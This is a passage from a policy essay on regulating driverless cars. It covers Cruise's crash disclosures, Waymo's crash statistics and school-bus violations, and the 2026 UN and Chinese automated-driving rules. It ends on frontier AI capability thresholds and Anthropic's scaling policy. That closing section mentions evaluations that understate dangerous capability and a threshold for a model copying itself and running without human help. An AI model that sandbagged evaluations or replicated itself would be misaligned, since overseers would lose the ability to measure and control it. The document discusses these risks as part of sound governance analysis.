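Any regime built on the developer's own argument has this weakness, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and is usually the first to learn of a defeater. A good reviewer can correct for confirmation bias in how the developer interprets the facts in the file, but not for facts the developer left out. An omission also casts doubt on the rest of the case. Once Cruise had failed to mention the worst part of its worst crash, the DMV had reason to doubt its test results and mileage figures too,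 and had no measurements of its own to use instead. Suspending the permits was a reasonable response, even though the crash had revealed only one specific defect.

A regime based on tests depends less on what the manufacturer discloses, but only for the things it tests. An authority that runs a mannequin test itself can see the result directly. That result is still only reliable if the car behaves in the test as it does on the road, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Open-world failures usually show up first on the road, where the authority needs somebody to report them. NHTSA's vehicle standards rely on tests, but the agency depended on Cruise's crash reports as much as the DMV depended on Cruise's briefings.

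Regulators could reduce this dependence by obtaining recordings directly. City officials noticed the second movement when they watched the video without interruptions. Cruise had not told NHTSA about the dragging, and the agency learned of it from the video file Cruise sent. The full video existed by 2:14 am, less than five hours after the crash. The 2026 UN and Chinese rules include in-service reporting duties. Such duties would be harder to evade if recordings went to the authority automatically, before anyone at the company had decided how to describe them.

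## Waymo's crash record and the school buses

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. But during the 2025–26 school year, its cars kept driving past school buses that had stopped for children, even after a recall meant to fix the problem. A regulator who wanted to certify the cars on their record would need to know how much this mileage can prove, and why it revealed so little about how the cars behave around school buses.

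### What miles can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. A fairly dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while, so this doesn't show that the cars never kill anyone, but it does rule out high death rates. If deaths occur independently at a true rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

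e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Even with no deaths, the 24 million kilometres that supervised Teslas covered in the Netherlands would rule out only death rates above 125 per billion kilometres, 25 times the Dutch average.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death during those miles would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

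Even then, the fleet would have shown only that it is probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring its death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The margin of error on a count of k deaths is roughly 1.96/√k, which falls to 20% when k is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so a fleet can show within a few million miles that it causes fewer than human drivers do.

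### Events of a new kind

A regulator worried about open-world failures also wants to know how often the cars will meet something new. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a log contains N events, and N₁ of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about N₁/N.

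For example, a fleet might log 100 odd events in a week: 45 double-parked vans, 30 cyclists riding the wrong way, 18 fallen branches and seven one-offs, including a loose horse and a sofa. The Good-Turing estimate is then 7/100, or 7%. This is the chance that an event picked at random from the log is of a kind that the other 99 don't include, since only the one-offs are. If the fleet has another 100 odd events next week, about seven will be unlike anything in the log.

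This is one of the few ways to quantify the unknown situations in ISO 21448. But it estimates only how often new situations arise, not how dangerous they are, and the result changes if an analyst groups the horse with several dogs under "animals". It also assumes that next week's driving will resemble last week's, which is doubtful when the fleet enters a new city. Finally, it counts only logged events, so if the software drives past a stopped bus without registering anything odd, the estimate won't include that event.

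### Old miles and new software

The rule of three assumes that the same driver covered all the miles, but each software release is to some extent a new driver. Judging by Waymo's totals for December 2025 and June 2026, its fleet covers about 3.5 million miles a week. A single release would have to stay in use for a year and a half to reach 275 million miles. If a new release goes two weeks without a death, that rules out only death rates above about 40 times the human average.

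Waymo therefore pools data from different software releases. It argues that splitting the data would leave too little statistical power, and that research on emergency braking routinely pools systems from different makers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis have prevented injuries so far. But to certify the next release, somebody has to argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, which is hard to show after retraining. Miles driven on earlier releases are still evidence, but how much weight they deserve depends on that argument, which is similar to those in a safety case.

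### Waymo against the average driver

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Waymo uses those reports to count its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault. It compares them with police records of crashes involving human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for them.

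| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

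Waymo shows its confidence intervals on charts. The intervals in this table are rough recalculations that account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. The counts in the first three rows are derived from Waymo's published percentages.

Neither chance nor the correction for unreported crashes can explain the difference in injuries. Without the correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The advantage varies by type of crash, from 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections to 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

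The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The count was also three in December 2025, about 100 million miles earlier. Average human drivers would have had about 20 more such crashes over those miles. Waymo's cars may have improved or been lucky, but some police reports may also be missing.

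Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, and groups them with serious injuries. Its total mileage is just short of RAND's 275 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that its cars are no worse than the national average. That average also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city driving.

Waymo has some indirect evidence about deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have, but they don't show whether the software makes dangerous mistakes that people don't, such as driving off with someone under the car.

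### Who checks the figures

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. Its researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo publishes its mileage and the identifier of each crash report, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

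*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the general conclusion. It adds that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates, and a robotaxi company with a high rate could hide it by withholding its mileage.

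Other critics question how widely the results apply. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Waymo acknowledges that the cities where it operates get little snow and that its benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day.

Average human drivers are also a fairly low standard, since they include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Before a release, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, much like the careful driver in UN Regulation 157. It says it can't do the same for crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re did compare Waymo with drivers of newer cars, and the result changed little. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general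 and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo uses a safety case, rather than its crash record, to argue that its cars are safe enough. The top-level claim of the safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo breaks this claim down by type of hazard, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses the evidence for each new release before the public rides in it. The review covers the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, and operations such as remote assistance. Waymo then uses the crash record to check whether the process worked.

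Waymo has published its acceptance criteria in a paper, which gives outsiders more to criticise than Cruise did but doesn't let them check the evidence for a particular release. Waymo calls the safety case an "independent analysis" of its release process, although it is also the company's own explanation of why it considers the cars safe. An outside auditor did examine the remote assistance programme and found that it followed industry best practice.

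Waymo argues against waiting until it can prove more, citing another RAND study that modelled the release of automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers. In that model, releasing them early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer cars. This is a good reason not to demand billions of miles of driving before any release, but it depends on the cars really being safer and on developers fixing the faults that appear.

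### The school bus failures

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars also have a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. The two rules did not conflict until a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo told the regulator in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars stopped for a school bus then sometimes treated themselves as blocking it and drove on. Cruise's robotaxi had made a similar error after its collision.

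Most of the fleet had the new software by mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and along its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. A media report of the incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency inferred that earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

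Waymo's first known case, recorded by its own monitoring, was also on 22 September. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. The company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. It later told NHTSA that it knew of no collisions and 12 traffic citations for this, all from before the update was complete.

The school district in Austin, Texas, also counted violations, using cameras on its buses. In a letter of 20 November, quoted in Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the district reported an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, since Waymo had only started installing it that day. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

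In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, a formality because every car already had the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses.

### After the fix

CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* puts the Austin school district's count at 20 violations in early December. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts it at 24 by mid-January. School was in session for roughly four weeks between the two counts. The old rate would have produced about six violations in those weeks, and a count of four or fewer would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The district's figures therefore gave little evidence that the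 update had worked.

One of the new cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus coming the other way. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. Two days later, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route.

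The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. By then, according to Education Week (2026), Atlanta's schools had also asked Waymo not to operate during school runs. Also on 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. NHTSA (2026) is investigating that crash separately. Waymo reported the crash to the agency within hours and said the child's injuries were minor.

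On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the company's software fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

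Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but police don't issue a citation for every violation, and the figure comes from Waymo. If there were also no violations, that would be good evidence that the rate has fallen. At the old rate, Austin alone would have had about 30 violations over some 20 weeks of school. By the rule of three, zero violations in that time would put the new rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate, with 95% confidence.

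### Why the crash record missed it

Passing a school bus is dangerous because a child might step out, though usually none does. None of the known violations caused a crash, so they didn't affect Waymo's crash rates. Even if one of the cars had injured a child, injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 184 and the reduction would still have been 82%. A crash rate can be very low while the cars keep doing something dangerous, as long as the danger arises rarely or the cars have been lucky.

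Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo may be right that they do it more often. But unlike human drivers, thousands of Waymo's cars can share one software fault, and they are liable to repeat the mistake wherever the same circumstances arise. A fine might change one person's habits, but the fleet will drive the same way until engineers change the software. A good update, however, corrects every car at once.

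Waymo's refusal to suspend service during school runs can be defended on safety grounds. Suppose its Austin fleet drives 400,000 miles a week, a quarter of them during school runs, and that average human drivers would cover that quarter during a suspension. On Waymo's figures for Austin, the human drivers would cause about 0.017 more serious-injury crashes a week than Waymo's cars. At 1.5 illegal passings a week, a suspension would reduce serious injuries only if more than about one passing in 90 seriously hurt someone. The real risk may well have been lower, because the cars could still detect and brake for children.

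However, this argument only compares a suspension with doing nothing. Waymo could have kept most of the benefit by routing cars away from bus stops at those hours. The argument also relies on an average to excuse a specific danger to children, and few parents would accept that excuse from a human driver with a good record.

### What should have caught the failure

A stopped school bus is one of the most foreseeable situations on an American road, but no federal performance standard tests how a driverless car responds to one. Such a test would be cheap and would fit with the tests of traffic-rule compliance in the 2026 UN and Chinese rules. It would have to be repeated for each release, since the cars began passing stopped buses only after the August software update. A few runs could miss the failure, because the cars drove on only when the software determined that they were in the way. By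 the rule of three, 20 successful runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%. A test on a closed track would also have missed the January failure unless it included the remote assistants.

Waymo's safety case should have caught the problem before the August release. The company says it evaluates every release against its criteria, so it presumably evaluated this one. A reviewer who asked which driving rules depended on the new predictions would have found the rule about priority vehicles, and a simulated school bus could then have revealed the conflict. The review of the fix had a narrower gap, because correcting the one cause identified in the recall report was not enough to establish that the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm, whatever the software or a remote assistant concludes. A general audit of remote assistance could not replace measuring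 how often the assistants answered questions about stopped school buses correctly.

In-service monitoring worked best at first. Waymo recorded a case of a car illegally passing a school bus within days of the wide deployment and had updated every car eight weeks later. A count of illegally passed buses would make a good safety performance indicator, but Waymo alone decided how to respond when the violations continued.

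Outsiders also had better evidence than in the Cruise case, because the buses carried their own cameras. The Austin district could show that the cars were still breaking the law, but it could not make Waymo stop. NHTSA had power over recalls, but its crash-reporting rules did not cover violations without a crash, and it opened its query into the fix almost a year after Waymo installed it. If the recall had required Waymo to report every illegally passed bus for the next few months, the agency could have opened that query in January.

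## The 2026 UN and Chinese rules for automated driving

When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, no federal rule required the company to report violations that hurt nobody, and no federal authority had reviewed the software release that caused them. Two sets of rules from the summer of 2026 address both reporting and software review, though not in the United States. On 24 June the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, which share most of their technical content. On 30 July China issued a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

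Both sets of rules combine a safety case with tests, but the UN rules rely less on the tests. In the World Forum's account from its March session, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Regulation 157 had relied mainly on fixed tests, with an audit covering the rest.

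### One set of requirements, two treaties

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains why there are two texts. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, mostly use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. The global regulation is a template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into domestic law.

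Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) to the treaty's members, dated 30 July, gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate of about a month after the vote.

### What the vehicle must do

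An automated driving system must be "free from unreasonable safety risks" and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American industry lobby, quotes several more specific duties from the draft global regulation of January 2026. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and the system must comply with local traffic rules. After a collision, the vehicle must remain stationary unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it otherwise. Most changes to the draft between January and June were small.

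The duty to stay put would have kept Cruise's robotaxi from dragging the woman underneath it, regardless of how she got there. The Alliance objects that the duty seems to depend on help always being nearby, which is not the case in much of the United States. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), partly addresses this objection. Police could give instructions by lights, sirens or audio messages, and the manufacturer could rely on remote staff to respond. The car may still block a lane for an hour on an empty rural road.

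None of these duties has a numerical threshold. The drafters' guidance was meant to explain how a manufacturer should apply the comparison with a human driver, but a July proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves the method to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may simulate a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, list the behaviours of a careful driver and show that the system has them, or combine the two. It must explain its choice and account for national differences.

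Suppose one manufacturer assumes that a careful driver starts braking 0.8 seconds after a hazard appears, and another assumes 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the slower driver travels almost 10 metres further before braking. The same car could therefore pass when compared with the slower driver and fail when compared with the faster one.

### Evidence about the company and the vehicle

The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, a set of processes for finding risks, deciding who deals with them and checking that they have been dealt with. These processes must cover the whole life of the automated driving system, including parts from suppliers. The authority audits them, and Uber's self-driving division would presumably have failed such an audit in 2018.

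The safety case covers how a particular car drives, which an audit of this kind reveals little about. In the January draft, it has three parts. The manufacturer describes the system and its operational design domain, explains how the design deals with hazards, and argues from evidence that the result is safe enough. An independent reviewer must review the case, although the draft did not require the reviewer to come from outside the company. These requirements resemble those of UL 4600, but under Regulation 185 an authority also reads the argument and can refuse to approve the vehicle.

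The safety case has to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and the Alliance complains that the draft does not specify how many are enough. The European Commission proposed guidance under which a manufacturer could measure its coverage by operating environment, required system behaviour, scenario type and traffic rule. Assessors would look at how these measures overlap, because according to a footnote no single one can robustly document coverage. Checking the overlaps is sensible because a company might have tested both night driving and school buses thoroughly without ever testing an encounter with a school bus at night.

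Much of the evidence will come from simulation, alongside track tests and driving on real roads. The UN rules therefore also require the manufacturer to show that its simulator is credible. SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system that exists only in simulation, illustrates the need, since a simulator that draws people too clearly would make them seem easier to detect than they are on real roads. In the January draft, these requirements also covered the qualifications of individual staff who run the simulation software. The Alliance calls that extremely prescriptive, and it has a point, because a well-qualified engineer can still build a poor simulator. Comparing simulated and real runs of the same scenario would reveal a poor simulator more directly than checking staff qualifications.

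### One claim from manufacturer to authority

Suppose a robotaxi company wants approval under Regulation 185 and claims that its car never drives off with a person underneath. The details are invented, but the steps follow the rules and the draft guidance.

1. **Management.** After reading about the Cruise crash, an engineer records "moving after a collision" as a hazard, and a named manager takes responsibility for it. The auditors later look at this record to see whether the company's process works in practice.
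2. **Argument.** The company argues that the car stops after any impact and stays there. This depends on two sub-claims: the car notices the impact even if the person is lying too low for most of its sensors, and no other rule, such as one for clearing a blocked lane, can release the brakes.
3. **Evidence.** Engineers simulate 10,000 impacts with bodies in different positions, and repeat 60 of them on a track with mannequins. They compare the sensor readings from the 60 track runs with the simulated ones to show that the simulator is realistic.
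4. **Independent review.** A reviewer notices that every simulation used a correct map. Cruise's map had an error in it, so this is a defeater for the second sub-claim. The company runs the simulations again with faulty maps.
5. **Assessment.** The authority reads the safety case and chooses some confirmatory tests. Under the Commission's proposed guidance it can base them on the system's design or on the claims themselves, run them in simulation, and set them inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. It picks 20 impacts in heavy rain.
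6. **Decision.** The car moves off in one of the 20. The company has to find out why, correct the software and revise the argument before the authority will approve it.

The authority was a little lucky in the last step. If the car moves off after 5% of such impacts, 20 randomly chosen tests have a 64% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). If it moves off after 1% of them, the chance is 18%. Confirmatory tests can therefore expose a manufacturer's badly wrong evidence, but they will usually miss a rare fault. An assessor can improve these odds by choosing tests where a fault seems likely, for instance by placing the mannequin low and near a front corner, where Cruise's car lost track of the woman.

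Two weaknesses could undermine the assessment. The January draft of the global regulation made confirmatory tests optional for each country. In September, the United Kingdom listed inconsistencies in Regulation 185, including requirements with no matching provision for how an authority should assess them. Manufacturers must still meet those requirements, but it's unclear who would detect a violation.

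### Reports from the road

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report to the authority. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting: prompt notification of critical occurrences, a short-term report on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. Vehicles must also carry a data recorder, so the authority does not have to rely on the manufacturer's account of a crash.

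It can be hard to decide what a recorder in a lorry should save. The associations of carmakers and parts suppliers warned that sudden braking is an unreliable sign of a crash and would trigger recordings too often to keep several months of data. A recorder triggered by a jolt could also easily miss a collision with a pedestrian, because a 40-tonne lorry that hits an 80-kilogram person loses only about 0.2% of its speed in the impact.

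The reporting duties would have covered Cruise's crash, because the woman was badly injured. They cover dangerous behaviour less completely when nobody is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a paper by SAE International, an engineering society, on vehicles that make an emergency stop. According to SAE, the text requires a report if the vehicle fails to reach a safe state, but not if it reaches one in an unsafe place. A robotaxi that parks across a tram line might therefore go unreported. In July the drafters removed wording about the choice of stopping place from the draft guidance and postponed further work on the issue to the next phase.

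Whether a manufacturer had to report illegal passings of school buses promptly would be a matter of judgement. Another SAE proposal would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. Waymo could have argued in good faith that two dozen passings without an injury in Austin were not an unreasonable risk. The periodic reports might still have revealed them, but months later. A short list of violations that a manufacturer must always report, whatever it thinks of the risk, would leave less room for dispute.

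The Commission has meanwhile been looking for leading indicators that do not depend on a list. It took 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of ordinary American drivers and checked which measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. When a random crash is compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranks the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and time to collision does so 83.2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are good results, although crashes are so rare that nearly all the alarms would still come from normal driving. Neither measurement would flag a car that drives past a stopped bus when no child is in the road.

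### China's standard

China helped write the global regulation and then made its own version stricter in form. In January its representative told the drafters that the national rule would build on their text with "additional and more detailed provisions". Under GB 44721-2026, the manufacturer compiles a safety file, China's counterpart to the safety case, and compares the system with a competent and attentive driver. Third parties also test the vehicle under national standards for track tests (GB/T 41798), public roads (GB/T 44719) and simulation (GB/T 47025).

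The tests make the Chinese regime more of a hybrid between a safety case and a performance standard. An assessor under Regulation 185 designs a few tests around the manufacturer's argument, whereas a Chinese testing body starts from published methods. Published methods bring the usual advantages of a performance standard, but also the risk that manufacturers tune their systems to the test. The safety file is supposed to cover what the tests leave out, so its value depends on whether reviewers treat it as more than an attachment to the test results.

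Two further documents are still drafts and could change before they take effect. One is a traffic law that would require automated driving systems to be tested on traffic rules. The other is a test standard from September 2026.

Testing automated cars on traffic rules is a good idea for the same reason as testing human learners on them. A regulator can write down what a car must do at a red light or a stopped school bus, and a failure is easy to recognise. The test could also cover behaviour after a crash, since Chinese law already requires drivers to stop at once and protect the scene. But traffic rules can conflict, as they did when Waymo's cars encountered school buses, and testing one rule at a time would not reveal such conflicts.

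### A situation on nobody's list

The three regimes differ most in what happens when the safety case or the tests have missed something.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 | GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation missing from every test list | General duties still apply, and the safety case has to argue for coverage | The same, once a country adopts it | The safety file has to cover it, since the fixed tests do not |
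| Who can reject the argument | The authority that receives the application | Whoever the adopting country chooses, possibly nobody before sale | The government, which decides what may go on sale |
| After an incident | Reports to the authority, with data from the recorder | Depends on how the country adopts the reporting duties | Reports and recorder data, with recalls through the market regulator |

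General duties are useful against open-world failures because they apply even in situations that the listed tests don't cover. If a robotaxi does something harmful that nobody had imagined, its manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that it passed every test, as it could under a pure performance standard. But a duty not to cause collisions mainly determines who is responsible after a failure, and doesn't help engineers find the dangerous situation beforehand.

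The drafters have also found that almost any boundary leaves something out. In May, Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft already described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question until July. A developer has to decide how large an animal must be for a car to brake for it, and a car will eventually meet an animal close to that size.

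Under Regulation 185, only the authority that grants an approval can reject the manufacturer's safety argument. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of authorities also applied to countries receiving an approved vehicle, the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the granting authority. Other members recognise that authority's approval, so a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be most sympathetic, and a second country would have no vote at which to object. Tesla's supervised system, by contrast, needs a vote of EU member states, and Swedish officials used that procedure to object to a speed setting. Countries still control their own traffic laws, so they can decide whether a car may drive itself on their roads.

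Finding the cause of an incident may also get harder. Japan has asked the drafters to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. Investigators could trace the Tempe and San Francisco crashes to particular rules, such as the one that erased Elaine Herzberg's path. An end-to-end system may have no such rule, and Japan lists reproducibility and root-cause analysis among its concerns. A manufacturer might then be able to show that retraining has removed the failure in the recorded situation, but not explain why it happened or where else it could occur.

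The Netherlands has proposed regulating how companies manage data, training and updates for AI. It says one advantage is that updated models would not need a new approval. This would save much work, but Waymo's school bus problem came from an update that had passed the company's release process. An authority should at least want to see which claims in the safety case an update affects.

### Vague criteria and unready assessors

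The Alliance and Consumer Reports want almost opposite things from regulators, but both find the comparison with a competent and careful driver too vague. Consumer Reports considers it a foundation, but insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance would drop it for now and rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which it considers more workable. This is an odd remedy, because "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "careful". Manufacturers may like the term mainly because American law already uses it, mostly in disputes over defects in cars already on sale.

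The drafters reply that a single number would be wrong for a regulation covering everything from a motorway system to a city robotaxi. Regulation 157 could specify a formula for cut-ins because it dealt with one kind of driving. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out numbers for particular situations. For example, authorities could agree on how quickly a careful driver reacts and let manufacturers argue about the rest.

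Few people may be qualified to judge these arguments. The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft contemplates, and notes that the draft does not clearly specify auditors' qualifications. The Alliance has an interest in saying this because it opposes review before sale, but the history of safety cases gives the objection some force. The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case did the job badly, even though the case concerned an aircraft with decades of service rather than a neural network.

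If assessors differ in skill, they will also differ in their judgements. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects the new rules to prevent fragmentation by setting uniform requirements and testing, according to the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). But a Dutch and a Japanese assessor might still apply the same requirements to one safety case and reach different verdicts, and nobody can know until they have tried. An inexpensive test would be to give several authorities the same case with a few planted defeaters and compare what they find.

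The guidance document is the drafters' main tool for keeping judgements consistent. In July they worked through nearly 60 requested changes to it. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation 185 could take effect about two months earlier, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft. The guidance adds no new obligations, so it can help an assessor and a manufacturer discuss what "sufficient" testing means but can't resolve a disagreement between them.

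Authorities can compare their interpretations of the rules at an implementation workshop, which first met on 15 October. A second phase of drafting begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with proposals due by January 2029. The topics include remote assistance, safety cases, leading indicators and end-to-end AI. Remote assistance, which contributed to one of Waymo's school bus violations, is the most urgent because robotaxi companies will have put many more cars on the road by 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), published by the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

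### The American position

The United States supported the global regulation but has not adopted it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), after a successful vote each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to begin its domestic process for adopting some or all of the text, and a country that decides it cannot do so tells the World Forum why in writing.

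NHTSA does not require developers to submit safety cases. Most recently, on 31 July 2026, it opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance. The update may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The public has until 31 July 2027 to comment, and NHTSA may extend that deadline.

American law partly explains the caution. Federal vehicle standards must be "objective", and no instrument can measure whether a safety case is convincing. The Alliance, which supported ratifying the global regulation, suggests putting any duty to write a safety case into a separate regulation on documents and records. It also maintains that NHTSA has no legal power to approve vehicles before sale. Consumer Reports accepts that the American system relies on self-certification but wants the agency or outside experts to assess each safety case independently. It fears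 that safety cases will otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants companies to report the miles they drive.

As a compromise between these positions, NHTSA could require every developer to keep a current safety case and hand it over on request. This would not have stopped Waymo's August release. But once a video from Atlanta showed a car driving around a school bus, the agency could have looked up what Waymo had claimed about school buses and on what evidence. It could then have judged the fix against that claim within weeks.

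The Alliance raises another problem that any such rule would have to address. In American lawsuits, the injured person's lawyers can demand a company's internal documents, and the Alliance wants protection against courts treating safety analyses as admissions. A good safety case records unresolved doubts, which a plaintiff could use as evidence against the company, so companies might write down fewer of them. Complete secrecy would be a bad solution because it would also shield a company that had identified a hazard and ignored it. Congress or the courts would have to decide how far to protect these records.

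## Capability thresholds for frontier AI models

No government has written a counterpart to Regulation 157 for frontier AI. The nearest equivalents are policies that AI companies wrote for themselves, based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards the company chose in advance. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can significantly help an undergraduate make a biological weapon unless it has filters that block requests for such help. Like a performance standard, this rule has a test, a level and a consequence.

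Unlike a carmaker, which wants its car to do well on the track, an AI company testing whether its model can help make a weapon would prefer a low score, because a high one brings expense and delay. A low score can result from careless testing as easily as from a harmless model.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They add that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

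Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with "AI Safety Levels", which were sets of safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, it was supposed to pause development and deployment.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closest to a performance standard. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists some of its numerical requirements. Testers had to devote 1% of computing power to elicitation (getting a model's best possible performance) and leave a sixfold safety margin below the dangerous level. One threshold concerned a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, and reaching it automatically triggered stronger safeguards.

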